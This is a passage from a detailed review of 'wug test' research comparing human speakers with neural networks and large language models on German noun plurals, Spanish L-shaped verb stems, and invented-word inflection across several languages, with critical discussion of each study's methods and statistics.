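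The networks' less probable answers did not contain the missing variety. For *Spert*, one network's top five were *Sperte*, *Spelte*, *Spente*, *Sperten* and *Fspern*. Only *Sperte* and *Sperten* simply add a German plural ending to the noun. An exemplar model that chooses among fixed classes cannot make such mistakes, but an encoder-decoder must spread its probability over every possible string of letters.

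### How much gender matters

*Conditioning, but on which distribution?* (McCurdy, Lopez and Goldwater, 2020) describes a second experiment, which presented the same nouns in all three genders to 92 speakers and 25 networks. Each speaker saw eight nouns in each gender. Both groups used -(e)n more for feminine nouns and -e more for the others, but gender affected the networks far more. Speakers used -(e)n for 33% of feminine nouns and 26% of the rest. Zaretsky and Lange had found a somewhat larger difference, 33% against 19%.

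McCurdy and colleagues then compared the answers with two sets of frequencies from real German nouns, one that ignores gender and one that takes it into account. The table shows linear correlations across the 72 combinations of noun and gender.

| Answers from | Frequencies that ignore gender | Frequencies within each gender |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Networks | 0.41 | 0.62 |

This helps explain why speakers in the first experiment gave so many neuter nouns the ending -(e)n. That ending is rare among neuter nouns but very common in German as a whole, and speakers' answers followed the overall frequencies more closely than the frequencies among neuter nouns.

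Speakers may have relied on sound instead. McCurdy and colleagues also counted plural endings in only those nouns that, like the test nouns, have one syllable and end in a consonant. With gender ignored, these frequencies correlated at 0.78 with speakers' answers. Most real nouns of this kind are masculine or neuter, so speakers may have learned that gender adds little to what they can predict from sound. Or participants may have paid little attention to an article in front of a meaningless word. A network cannot ignore the gender symbol in this way, because the symbol was useful for thousands of nouns during training.

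### A look inside a network

Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, examined how a network arrives at a plural ending. They trained five recurrent encoder-decoders on about 46,000 nouns. The networks read each word once, from left to right, and had no attention, so the decoder received information about the noun only through the encoder's final state. The researchers could therefore look for the plural class in that state.

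The five networks used -s surprisingly often on the invented nouns, and more for Non-Rhymes than for Rhymes, which resembled the behaviour Marcus and colleagues had attributed to a rule. But when Dankers and colleagues trained 95 more networks, this difference was not statistically reliable.

They also found that word length was a simpler reason for the frequent use of -s. Nouns in -s averaged eight letters in the training data, compared with about eleven for all nouns, while the invented nouns averaged fewer than five. When the researchers lengthened real nouns by putting *See*, *Haupt* or *Lieblings* in front of them, the networks used -s less often. German speakers have no reason to do this, since *Lieblingsauto* ("favourite car") takes the same ending as *Auto*. The networks had learned to rely on length, which works fairly well on real nouns but has nothing to do with how German forms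 plurals.

Word length can explain why -s was common on invented nouns in general, but probably not why a network would use it more for Non-Rhymes. The Non-Rhymes average 5.1 letters and the Rhymes 4.1, so a network that simply used -s for shorter words should use it more for Rhymes. Unusual letter combinations, which also occur in borrowed words, are another possible cue.

To find out when a network selects an ending, Dankers and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the network's answer from its internal state at a given point in the word. For -(e)n, a probe already did well after the network had read only the gender symbol. For the other endings, probes improved as the network read more of the noun, which suggests that the last letters matter.

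The probes did no better than a simple lookup that guesses the ending from the noun's gender and last two letters. That lookup had an F1 of 0.96 for -(e)n but only 0.56 for -s, and the probes did worse than it on -er and -s. The networks' answers for the common endings therefore depend largely on those two cues. Their use of -s is harder to predict from either the cues or the networks' internal state.

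A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. Dankers and colleagues therefore changed the encoder's final state h before the decoder wrote anything:

new h = h − α∇L(h).

L is the probe's error in predicting the correct ending, ∇L(h) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α sets the size of the change. Each intervention thus moved the state towards one from which the probe would predict the correct ending. The researchers tried this on partly trained networks, using nouns that the networks had given a wrong ending.

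The change corrected 43% of these errors for nouns that should take -(e)n, 18% to 25% for -e, -er and no ending, and only 9% for -s. It sometimes damaged the rest of the word, but it rarely produced a different wrong ending. This is good evidence that the networks use at least part of what the probes detect, particularly for -(e)n. The low rate for -s is consistent with the behavioural finding that the networks have no robust way to identify nouns that take it.

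### Transformers on the same nouns

Wiemerslage and colleagues also tested their English models on German, using McCurdy and colleagues' training data and speakers. The transformer again matched people's ratings best. The table compares its rank correlations across the 24 nouns with those of the recurrent network that uses Kirov and Cotterell's design. It omits plurals without an ending because no model ever gave one as its first choice.

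| Ending | Transformer, production | Transformer, ratings | Recurrent network, production | Recurrent network, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| -e | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| -er | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| -s | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The correlation of 0.71 for -s is striking because networks were supposed to be unable to handle this ending. With only 24 nouns, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 0.9, but it is clearly above zero. The transformer also gave -s a higher average probability on Non-Rhymes than on Rhymes, in line with speakers' ratings.

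However, a rank correlation does not show whether the transformer used -s as often as speakers do. Wiemerslage and colleagues looked at each model's first choices and found most of the faults McCurdy and colleagues had reported, though the transformer's were milder. It still gave -e too often, especially on Non-Rhymes. Its second most common ending was -(e)n, as for speakers, but it gave -(e)n a higher probability on Rhymes than on Non-Rhymes, the opposite of what speakers do.

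Beser found no such advantage for the transformer. He trained 25 transformers and 25 recurrent networks on random samples of 4,000 CELEX nouns, and neither design matched McCurdy and colleagues' speakers well. For -s, the rank correlation with speakers was 0.01 for the transformers and 0.44 for the recurrent networks. The transformers never used -(e)n for the invented nouns.

Differences between the two studies could explain this. Wiemerslage and colleagues trained on more than twice as many nouns as Beser and compared the probabilities of given plurals, whereas Beser compared the plurals his models produced. As in Ma and Gao's English study, comparing only the forms produced can hide small differences in probability. The transformer's match to speakers is therefore clearest in its probabilities and much weaker in the plurals it produces.

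### The Tolerance Principle and German nouns

Yang's Tolerance Principle is another way to handle a system without a majority. It allows a productive rule at most N/ln N exceptions among N words. The next table shows whether the most common ending in each group meets this limit, based on McCurdy and colleagues' counts.

| Group | Nouns | Exceptions allowed | Most common ending | Actual exceptions |
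|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 11,243 | 1,205 | -(e)n | about 7,050 |
| Neuter | 2,606 | 331 | -e | about 1,250 |
| One syllable | 570 | 89 | -e | about 190 |
| Rhyming with test nouns | 642 | 99 | -e | about 180 |

No plural ending comes close to being productive across all German nouns, and -s is further from it than most. On this account, a learner has to divide the nouns into groups and look for a rule in each.

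Feminine nouns are the clearest success. In Dankers and colleagues' data, guessing -(e)n for every feminine noun gives an F1 of 0.90. Combined with the frequencies they report, this implies that roughly 7% of about 25,000 feminine nouns are exceptions. That is below the limit for a group of that size, which is just under 10%, so -(e)n would be productive. The estimate is rough because the F1 score measures agreement with their networks' answers, which were occasionally wrong.

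Neuter nouns are harder, since -e does not qualify as a rule even among those that sound most like the test nouns. If no finer division produces a rule, speakers have to answer by analogy, and we would expect them to disagree about the plural of *das Bral*. The same calculation makes it puzzling that speakers used -(e)n so often, because few similar nouns take that ending.

Caleb Belth and colleagues turned this search for groups into a program. If no ending passes the threshold, the program divides the nouns by gender or by their last letters and repeats the test on each group, which produces a decision tree. When Dankers and colleagues trained it on their own data, it predicted the right final letter for 89.0% of new nouns, compared with 92.3% for their networks.

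The tree and the networks rely on much the same information, gender and the last few letters of the noun, although only the tree uses explicit rules. The tree gives each noun a single ending, so reproducing the mixture of *Brale*, *Bralen* and *Bräler* that speakers produce would require either different trees for different speakers or a way to choose among endings when no rule is productive.

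## Spanish verbs with an irregular stem pattern

The English and German tests mostly concern which of several patterns speakers extend to invented words. Spanish has an irregular pattern that speakers may not extend at all, even though they use verbs with this pattern every day.

### The stem of *pongo*

Spanish has two sets of present tense forms, the indicative for ordinary statements and the subjunctive after expressions such as "I hope that". The verb *poner* ("put") has two stems, *pong-* and *pon-*.

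| Person | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| I (*yo*) | pongo | ponga |
| you (*tú*) | pones | pongas |
| he or she | pone | ponga |
| we | ponemos | pongamos |
| you (plural) | ponéis | pongáis |
| they | ponen | pongan |

In the present tense of *poner* ("put"), the stem *pong-* appears in every subjunctive form but only in the *yo* form of the indicative. Linguists call this pattern L-shaped because those seven cells form an L in the verb table. They call any such stem pattern, with no basis in sound or meaning, a morphome. "I put" and "that they put" share neither person nor mood, so meaning doesn't explain the shared stem. The endings after *pong-* all begin with *o* or *a*, but no sound rule of present-day Spanish adds a *g* before those vowels. The regular verb *comer* ("eat"), for example, keeps one stem in *como*, *comes* and *coma*.

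The pattern began as a sound change. Consonants changed before vowels such as *e* but not before *o* or *a*, which produced pairs like *dices* and *digo* ("you say", "I say"). Long after the change had ended, speakers extended the pattern to verbs the change had never affected, such as Portuguese *ouvir* ("hear"), which has *ouves* but *ouço*.

*Frequency matters* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2024) counts 300 L-shaped verbs among roughly 5,200, or about 6%. Nearly half change their last consonant as *conoces/conozco* ("know") does. Another 25 supposedly alternate between the sounds of *g* and *j*. These are probably verbs like *proteger* ("protect"), whose stem changes only in spelling between *proteges* and *protejo*, so the count seems to include some regular verbs.

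### 107 speakers and 15 invented verbs

Nevins, Rodrigues and Tang (2015), in *The rise and fall of the L-shaped morphome*, tested whether speakers still extend the pattern. They gave 107 Spanish speakers 15 invented verbs with two stems each, mixed with 15 that had only one. In one item, participants learned that you *llutes* only with your right hand but I *lluso* with either, and had to complete the sentence "It's necessary that you ____ with both hands".

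| Forms shown | Form requested | L-shaped answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| lluso (*yo*), llutes (*tú*) | subjunctive, *tú* | llusas | llutas |
| lluso (*yo*), llutes (*tú*) | subjunctive, he or she | llusa | lluta |
| llutes (*tú*) and a subjunctive form, such as llusas | indicative, *yo* | lluso | lluto |

No real Spanish verb alternates between the consonants in these items, such as *t* and *s* or *p* and *f*. Nevins and colleagues chose these consonants so that participants could not copy a verb like *poner* and would have to rely on the abstract pattern.

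Of the 107 participants, 77 (72%) gave the other answer more often than the L-shaped one. The other answer was also more common for each of the 15 verbs, and on average it was about twice as common. The preference held for both orders of presentation and every form requested.

Nevins and colleagues concluded that speakers favour links between forms that share a grammatical property. *Llutas* has the stem of the other *tú* form, and *lluto* has the stem of the other indicative form. However, participants also preferred *lluta* to *llusa*, even though *lluta* shares neither person nor mood with *llutes*. One explanation is that "you" and "he or she" both exclude the speaker. Another is that people distrust the *yo* form because so many verbs are irregular there. A third is that participants preferred the *tú* indicative as a starting point because every item included it.

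In similar experiments, 65% of 249 Portuguese speakers and 73% of 135 Italian speakers also preferred the other answer. But *The cognitive reality of morphomes* (Cappellaro, Dumrukcic and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion from a pilot study of Italian. According to *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, participants in that study chose between two ready-made forms, and about 60% preferred the L-shaped one.

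Cappellaro and colleagues suggested that the pattern is more productive in Italian than in Spanish. This can't explain the disagreement, because the Italian speakers in the 2015 experiment avoided the pattern about as much as the Spanish speakers did. They also argued, more persuasively, that unfamiliar consonant changes stop people from noticing any resemblance to real L-shaped verbs. Choosing between two forms is also easier than producing one.

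### Changing the share of irregular verbs

Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues gave transformers a similar task with real verbs. The input was two forms of a verb, each with a tag for its person, number and mood, plus the tag of the form to produce. Each model learned from a sample of 333 verbs, minus those set aside for testing. They varied the share of L-shaped verbs in the sample and trained 12 models at each level. The table shows the percentage of new verb forms that the models got right, first counting the whole word and then only the stem.

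| L-shaped verbs in training (%) | L-shaped, whole word | Regular, whole word | L-shaped, stem | Regular, stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8 | 61.8 | 56.7 | 68.6 |
| 50 | 72.3 | 55.2 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| 90 | 88.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 | 31.1 |

With equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs, the models did better on the irregular ones, by 17 percentage points for whole words but only 7 for stems. Much of the advantage therefore came from the endings. L-shaped verbs belong to the *-er* and *-ir* classes, which share most of their present tense endings, whereas regular verbs also include the *-ar* class. Prefixes may have helped too, since a model could learn *poner* in training and then be tested on *componer*.

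As in Ma and Gao's English experiment, the models did badly on regular verbs when those verbs were rare in training, which suggests that they had not learned a default.

The models also seem to have learned particular consonant changes rather than the general link between the *yo* form and the subjunctive. When trained on 10% L-shaped verbs, they got 69% of forms right for verbs like *conocer*, but only 26% for verbs like *decir* (*dices/digo*), whose consonant change was rare or absent in training. Their errors usually left the consonant unchanged, as in *conozo* for *conozco*. Even when both input forms had the required irregular stem, so they could have copied it, they got only 46% of whole words right.

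Accuracy also depended on the order of the two input forms. When the correct answer used an L-shaped verb's ordinary stem and only one input form had that stem, accuracy was 38% if that form came first and 4% if it came second. Accuracy on regular verbs dropped similarly, from 67% to 35%, although their stem never changes.

### Five transformers

*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* compares five designs to test whether treating the tags differently would help. A standard transformer numbers every input symbol by position, so a tag's position depends on the length of the word before it. Three of the five designs gave every tag position zero and numbered only the sounds. The designs also differed in whether they represented a tag as a single symbol, a series of symbols or a list of grammatical features.

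The next table shows the percentage of new forms that each design got right with 10% L-shaped verbs in training.

| Design | Tag position | L-shaped, whole word | Regular, whole word | L-shaped, stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single symbol | numbered | 37 | 62 | 57 |
| Series of symbols | numbered | 10 | 58 | 40 |
| Single symbol | fixed | 58 | 72 | 71 |
| Seven features | fixed | 55 | 68 | 68 |
| Four features | fixed | 56 | 67 | 75 |

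Fixing the position of the tags clearly helped, but how they represented grammatical features made little difference. The exact percentages are less certain because each test set contained only about seven L-shaped verbs. With 90% L-shaped verbs, all five designs got 88% to 90% of irregular forms right but only 24% to 29% of regular ones.

The researchers concluded that the three fixed-position designs had learned the L shape as a structure, because a clustering program separated the seven cells of the L from the other five using the models' stem accuracy in each cell. But the researchers had first subtracted the accuracy in the other five cells from 1, which can produce this separation by itself. If a model got 70% of stems right in every cell, the seven cells would score 0.7 and the other five would score 0.3, so the clusters would match the L shape perfectly. The models' better accuracy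 on L-shaped verbs is more convincing evidence of learning.

### Models and speakers on the same invented verbs

The researchers also tested all five designs on the 15 invented verbs from the 2015 experiment. Each verb appeared in eight versions, which differed in the forms shown and their order. In half of the versions, the form to produce was the *yo* form. The table shows how often the answer had the L-shaped stem. The models were trained on 10% L-shaped verbs.

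| | *Yo* form (%) | Subjunctive (%) | All answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 27–29 | 33 |
| Models with numbered tags | 47–50 | 47–50 | 48–49 |
| Models with fixed tags | 0–4 | 79–88 | 43–44 |

The models with fixed tags usually answered *llusas* when shown *lluso* and *llutes*, but almost always answered *lluto* when shown *llutes* and *llusas*. The researchers interpreted this as the models using one stem for the indicative and the other for the subjunctive. The results also fit a one-way version of the L-shaped pattern, because in the first case the models could have taken the stem of *llusas* only from the *yo* form, *lluso*.

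The paper overstates the contrast by describing speakers as doing the opposite and extending the pattern mainly to the *yo* form. Speakers preferred the other stem in both directions, only somewhat less strongly for the *yo* form.

The models with numbered tags used each stem about half the time. They may have chosen at random, or they may have copied the stem of the first form in the input. The test presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always copied the first stem would use each stem exactly half the time. The earlier effect of order on real verbs makes copying plausible, but the averages don't distinguish it from guessing.

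The title of *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* is misleading. The study used the standard transformers from *Frequency matters* and found the L-shaped stem in 43% to 49% of their answers, compared with 33% of speakers' answers. Random choice between the two stems would give about 50%, so these models mainly lacked the speakers' preference against the pattern. Training on more L-shaped verbs did not make the models use the L-shaped stem more often. They used it in 49% of answers when 10% of the training verbs were L-shaped, and in 43% when 90% were.

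The models also failed to reproduce how speakers' answers varied between verbs. The highest rank correlation with speakers was 0.25, for the models trained on 10% L-shaped verbs. With only 15 verbs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.3 to 0.7.

Models trained on 10% or 50% L-shaped verbs gave more L-shaped answers when an invented verb resembled a real L-shaped verb. Speakers showed no significant effect of similarity, but an effect would have been harder to detect because the analysis included only 749 of their answers, compared with about 8,000 from each group of models. The original experiment had also avoided familiar consonant changes, so the invented verbs may not have resembled real ones enough to influence speakers.

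### Evidence for and against each account

Nevins and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence for a dual-route account, in which speakers memorize the existing L-shaped verbs and apply a rule to new ones. They linked the pattern's decline to vocabulary growth. In texts from the past five centuries, *-ar* verbs made up a growing share of verb types, so the classes that contain L-shaped verbs became relatively less common. The L-shaped verbs survived because people use them often.

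Separate memory for irregular verbs could explain why speakers rarely said *llusas*, but it doesn't explain why they preferred *llutas*. A verb with the forms *lluso* and *llutes* is not regular, so the usual default does not determine which stem the next form takes. Explaining the choice also requires a preference for links between forms that share person or mood, which a single-route account could include too.

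The speakers' answers are harder to explain if people choose the most reliable rule. The *yo* form is the better guide to the subjunctive, because *pongo* predicts *ponga* just as *como* predicts *coma*. The *tú* form predicts the subjunctive of *comer* but not of *poner*. The minimal generalization learner, a program that scores rules by reliability, should therefore tend to favour *llusas*. Yang's Tolerance Principle does not settle the choice. It allows 604 exceptions among about 5,160 verbs, so a rule based on the *tú* form would still be productive despite its 300 L-shaped exceptions.

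If a network extends a pattern that speakers do not, its training data had enough examples to support that pattern, so something other than a lack of examples must explain why speakers avoid it. Such a result counts against that network as a model of speakers, but it is not evidence that speakers have a rule-like component. A rule that gave every subjunctive the stem of the *yo* form would always produce *llusas* and differ from speakers even more than the networks did.

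The networks' training also differed from speakers' experience. Each network learned from the present-tense forms of about 230 verbs, with no information about what the verbs mean or how often people use them. Speakers often hear irregular *yo* forms such as *doy* ("I give") and *sé* ("I know"), which might teach them not to rely on that form. A mismatch between networks and speakers could therefore come from the training data, even if people, like the networks, use one mechanism for all verbs.

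The reverse mismatch, in which speakers extend a pattern and a network does not, would count against the network if it had enough evidence to learn the pattern. The *yo* forms are not a clear case because speakers used the L-shaped stem in only 37% of their answers, though this was much more often than the fixed-tag models did.

Nevins and colleagues proposed testing invented verbs that closely resemble real ones, such as *mengo/mienes* beside *tengo/tienes* ("have"). They argued that more L-shaped answers on such verbs would support the dual-route account. But a single network that generalizes by similarity would also produce more L-shaped answers on them. A more useful test would use verbs that have a familiar consonant change but otherwise resemble no L-shaped verb. If speakers extended the pattern to those verbs, the unfamiliar consonants in the 2015 study probably kept speakers from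 showing that they knew it.

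## Wug tests of large language models

The networks described so far learned inflection from lists of paired word forms, such as *walk* and *walked*. Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of ordinary text, in which past tenses and plurals are unlabelled. Since 2023, researchers have given these models wug tests in more than a dozen languages, with scores from 0% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the prompts, invented words and scoring.

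### How the test changes

A model trained on running text encounters words in proportion to their use, so *went* and *said* appear very often in its training data. Each form appears in a sentence, often with clues to tense such as *yesterday*, but rarely next to its stem. In a wug test, the model has to infer from the prompt that it should inflect the word. A wrong answer may therefore result from an unclear prompt rather than an inability to inflect the word.

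Language models also process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. ChatGPT's tokens come from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. Suppose a tiny text contains *sing* six times, *ring* four times and *rink* three times. The procedure first joins *i* and *n* (13 occurrences), then *in* and *g* (10), then *s* and *ing* (6).

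| Word | Tokens after three joins |
|---|---|
| sing | sing |
| ring | r, ing |
| spling | s, p, l, ing |

*Spling* now shares a token with *ring* but none with *sing*, although all three rhyme. A model can treat *spling* like *sing* only if it has learned from other text that the two tokens end alike.

Models do learn some facts of this kind, as the experiment on *a* and *an* in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* shows. If z is the list of numbers that represents an invented token and d is the direction that encodes the relevant sound, the altered token is

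z(α) = z − (zᵀd)d + αd.

The middle term removes z's component along d, and α sets the component that replaces it. With z = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and α = −2, the result is (−2, 4). The researchers put 500 such tokens into prompts for translation from Chinese to English. Changing α strongly shifted the choice of article in all three models tested. However, the choice between *a* and *an* depends on how the next word begins, whereas the past tense depends on how a verb ends. Each invented word was also a single token, but an invented verb may be split across several.

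A general language model may also have been trained on the test words. *Wug* and *wugs* appear in many linguistics texts, so a model trained on those texts can reproduce the plural from memory. Researchers call this contamination. They can avoid it by inventing new words, but once they publish the list, later models may be trained on it.

### ChatGPT in four languages

In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) ran the first large wug test of a language model, the gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 version of ChatGPT. They made up words in four languages and collected answers from speakers.

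| Language | Invented words | Source of the words | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 verbs | irregular verbs with one or two letters changed | 28 |
| German | 174 nouns | a program that imitates German nouns | 21 |
| Tamil | 123 verbs | syllables of real verb roots | 5 |
| Turkish | 40 verbs and nouns | roots chosen to trigger particular sound changes | 1 |

An answer counted as correct if it matched one of the k most common answers from speakers. For *veed*, speakers gave *veeded* most often, then *ved*, then *vode*, so *ved* is wrong if k is 1 and right if k is 3. The main results use k = 5, except in Turkish, where the rules of the language allow only one answer.

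Weissweiler and colleagues tried a long prompt with a sentence to complete and a short one that only named the task. They gave each prompt with no examples, one example or several. For comparison, they trained five programs on real inflected words, about 10,000 each for English and German. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | English | German | Tamil | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
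| ChatGPT, worst prompt | 58.4 | 85.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT, best prompt | 82.8 | 88.9 | 43.4 | 59.0 |
| Simple program that learns prefixes and suffixes | 100.0 | 94.3 | 61.5 | 60.0 |
| Transformer | 98.0 | 92.9 | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| Network that infers one form from several others | 94.6 | 86.0 | 55.3 | 68.0 |
| Minimal generalization learner | 62.0 | 64.4 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Calderone and colleagues' network | 57.6 | 48.5 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
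| Average speaker, scored against the others | 87.6 | 87.9 | 43.9 | – |

Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT "massively underperforms purpose-built systems", especially in English, and that claims of humanlike language skills were premature. The first conclusion holds for the best of the trained programs, but ChatGPT beat the minimal generalization learner in every language except Tamil. That learner and Calderone and colleagues' network worked with sounds that another program had converted from spelling, which may have lowered their scores. The minimal generalization learner got only 78.7% of real English forms right in this study.

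ChatGPT performed closer to people than the conclusion suggests. With its best prompt, it came within five percentage points of the average speaker in English and within one in Tamil, and it did slightly better than the average speaker in German. These results slightly overstate ChatGPT's ability, because the best of six prompts will owe part of its score to chance. The Tamil comparison also uses five speakers who often disagreed.

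Turkish is the clearest failure, since its endings follow strict rules. For example, the accusative of the invented noun *börüt* is *börüdü*, because the *t* becomes *d* before a vowel and the vowel of the ending matches the vowels of the stem. But the scores in the table cover only ten words, so each word is worth ten percentage points. ChatGPT averaged at most 33% on three harder tasks, which required turning one inflected form into another.

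The English score is also puzzling, because the regular past tense was the most common human answer for all 50 verbs. A program that added *-ed* with the right spelling would therefore have scored 100% even at k = 1, where ChatGPT scored between 43% and 61%. But the average speaker gave the most common answer only about 67% of the time. Weissweiler and colleagues had made the verbs from irregular ones, which encourages irregular answers from both speakers and models.

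### What the prompt contributes

In English, ChatGPT got 58.4% right with the long prompt and no examples, but 82.8% with the short prompt and one example. In German, the six prompts produced almost the same score. None of the differences between models in the earlier English tests depended on the wording of an instruction.

The zero scores in Tamil are uninformative. The researchers left out Tamil instructions because ChatGPT handled them poorly, so the short prompt contained only the verb and a colon. Without an example, nothing in the prompt indicated that the task was to form the past tense. Similarly, adding a single example to the short Turkish prompt raised ChatGPT's score from 3% to 58%, too large a change to be explained by its knowledge of Turkish endings.

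The German speakers saw the example pair *Wug, Wugs* before they began, which might have made them readier to use -s. ChatGPT's examples were instead real words, one from each major inflection class. Any effect of *Wugs* would therefore be in the human answers, which served as the key. If the example led speakers to give more plurals in -s, more of ChatGPT's -s plurals counted as correct, particularly at k = 5, where an ending that few speakers chose could still qualify. Omitting the example for half the speakers, or replacing it with one in -e, would show whether it affected their answers.

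ChatGPT overused -s. When given several examples, it produced -s 79 times and -en 77 times for nouns that speakers most often inflected with -e. These counts must combine repeated runs, because 156 errors among 174 nouns would not fit its accuracy. Weissweiler and colleagues describe -en and -s as the most productive German plurals and suggest that ChatGPT exaggerates whatever is productive in the language. The *Wugs* example can't explain the overuse of -s, because if it raised speakers' use of -s, it would have made ChatGPT's overuse look smaller.

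The examples in ChatGPT's prompts are a more likely influence. A prompt with one noun from each class presents -s as often as -e, although more than six times as many German nouns take -e. The prompts without examples avoid this problem and are a better measure of ChatGPT's preferences. The prompts with one example (k = 1) could show the effect of the example directly, because each run used a different noun. Accuracy varied slightly more between those runs than between runs without an example (standard deviations of 3.9 and 2.5 percentage points), but accuracy alone can't show whether an example in -s led to more plurals in -s.

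### Real words instead of invented ones

Many of ChatGPT's wrong answers were correct forms of the wrong word.

| Invented word | ChatGPT's answer | Real word it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| dedo | did | do |
| blus | blushed | blush |
| fride | fried | fry |
| Ozeak | Ozeane | Ozean ("ocean") |
| Instite | Institute | Institut ("institute") |
| Schlave | Sklaven | Sklave ("slave") |

Weissweiler and colleagues call this real word bias. They found it mostly in English and German, the two languages with the most training text, and less in Turkish. In their explanation, ChatGPT uses the prompt to reach a point in its internal space of meanings and forms, rather than applying a rule to the stem. If a common real word lies close to that point, the model produces that word.

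The model may also be correcting spelling. Ordinary text contains many misspelled words, so a model predicting what comes after *fride* will often do best by treating it as a mistake. It may then inflect well but start from the wrong stem. The English items make this especially likely because each is only a letter or two away from a real verb. A test could separate the explanations by stating in the prompt that the word is new and correctly spelled, or by using words far from any real one.

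Weissweiler and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT did worse on words that its tokenizer splits into more fragments, and found no significant difference. They concluded that this splitting matters less for ChatGPT than other research had suggested. But the number of fragments is a crude measure, because it doesn't distinguish *spling*, whose last fragment may reveal its rhyme, from a word split into four unhelpful fragments. With only 50 English verbs, the test could also easily miss a moderate effect.

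### Berko's questions in six languages

*Morphology Matters* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 of Berko's original questions in six languages. GPT-4 translated the questions, then native speakers corrected the translations and adapted the invented words to each language. The questions covered plurals, tenses, possessives and words built from other words, such as diminutives. The prompts contained no examples.

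A native speaker rated each answer from 1 to 5. Answers rated 4 or 5 counted as correct, and those rated 3 counted only if they matched the rater's own answer. The table also shows each language's complexity score and its share of GPT-3's training text, which Dang and colleagues used as an estimate for the later models.

| Language | Share of training text (%) | Complexity score | GPT-3.5 correct (%) | GPT-4 correct (%) |
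|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 0.03 | −1.21 | 87 | 91 |
| French | 1.78 | 0.05 | 52 | 87 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 0.05 | 78 | 70 |
| Romanian | 0.17 | 0.11 | 56 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 0.54 | 0.29 | 56 | 74 |
| German | 1.68 | 0.46 | 66 | 62 |

GPT-4 averaged 74% and GPT-3.5 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dang and colleagues found that the models did worse in more complex languages, but that the amount of training text had no detectable effect.

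This conclusion depends heavily on Vietnamese, which does not inflect words. The right answer to a Vietnamese question is usually the invented word itself, with or without a separate word such as *đã* to mark the past. Averaged over the two models, accuracy has a correlation of −0.92 with complexity across the six languages. Without Vietnamese, the correlation is −0.49, which could easily be chance with five languages. The statistical analysis used every answer separately, but more answers in the same six languages add little evidence about what makes one language harder than another.

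The complexity score is also an imperfect measure of how predictable a language's forms are. Dang and colleagues distinguish how many forms a language has from how hard it is to predict a particular form, and conclude that only the second matters. But they base their measure of the second on how varied the words in a text are, and a language with many perfectly regular endings would also have varied words, even though its forms would be easy to predict.

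Dang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into four kinds. Sometimes the models left the word unchanged, as with Spanish *tass* instead of *tasses*. Sometimes they chose a wrong ending, or inflected a similar real word, as when they answered *Tassen* ("cups") for the German plural of *tass*. They also applied English endings to other languages, as in *binged* for the Vietnamese verb *bing*.

*Bing* is one of Berko's verbs, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned it from the English test. A simpler explanation is that the instruction before every question was in English. Half of Berko's adults also preferred *bang* or *bung*, so memorised results would not clearly favour *binged*. Repeating the question with an instruction in Vietnamese, and with a new verb, would distinguish the two explanations.

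One of the German errors shows the risk of relying on a single rater, as Dang and colleagues did for most languages. They counted *Lunen* as a wrong plural of *Lun* because they took it for an accusative where the question required the nominative *Lune*. But German nouns have the same plural form in both cases, and speakers in other experiments often choose -(e)n for invented nouns, so *Lunen* is a plausible answer that another rater might have accepted.

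Their German scores of 62% and 66% are close to the 62.2% that ChatGPT reached in the earlier study with a long prompt, no examples and k = 1. The same ChatGPT answers scored 86.5% at k = 5 only because that setting accepts more of the speakers' answers.

### Six models and 160 speakers

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek, along with 40 speakers of each language. The models and speakers formed the plurals of 30 invented nouns, such as *bocket* and *rospital*, made by changing the first consonant of real nouns. Each noun had one correct plural. The prompt included an example, which was *glorps* in English.

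Speakers got 84.8% right in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. Four of the models got every Spanish noun right, and Mistral also got every English one right. BERT, an older model, got almost nothing right in any language, probably because of the method. It fills a blank with one token from a fixed list, and an invented plural is unlikely to be on that list. Answers such as *tree* for *watellite* probably came from BERT.

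With BERT excluded, the models' overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the speakers'. In English, the models did significantly better, partly because of how Pantelidou and colleagues scored the answers. They expected *sunguses* as the plural of *sungus* and counted *sungi* as wrong, though it follows the pattern of *fungus* and *fungi*. Speakers also lost points for typing errors and for answering "yes" to what looked like a question.

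Some speakers replaced invented nouns with real ones, giving *computer* for *fomputer* and *satellites* for *watellite*, but Pantelidou and colleagues did not see this in the models. Real word bias therefore does not reliably show that a response came from a model, at least when the invented word differs from a familiar one by a single consonant.

Pantelidou and colleagues' main claim is that a language's number of speakers predicts the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity does. They used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text. Number of speakers and grammatical complexity predict almost the same ranking of the languages.

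| Basis | Languages from highest to lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicted from complexity | English, Spanish, Catalan, Greek |
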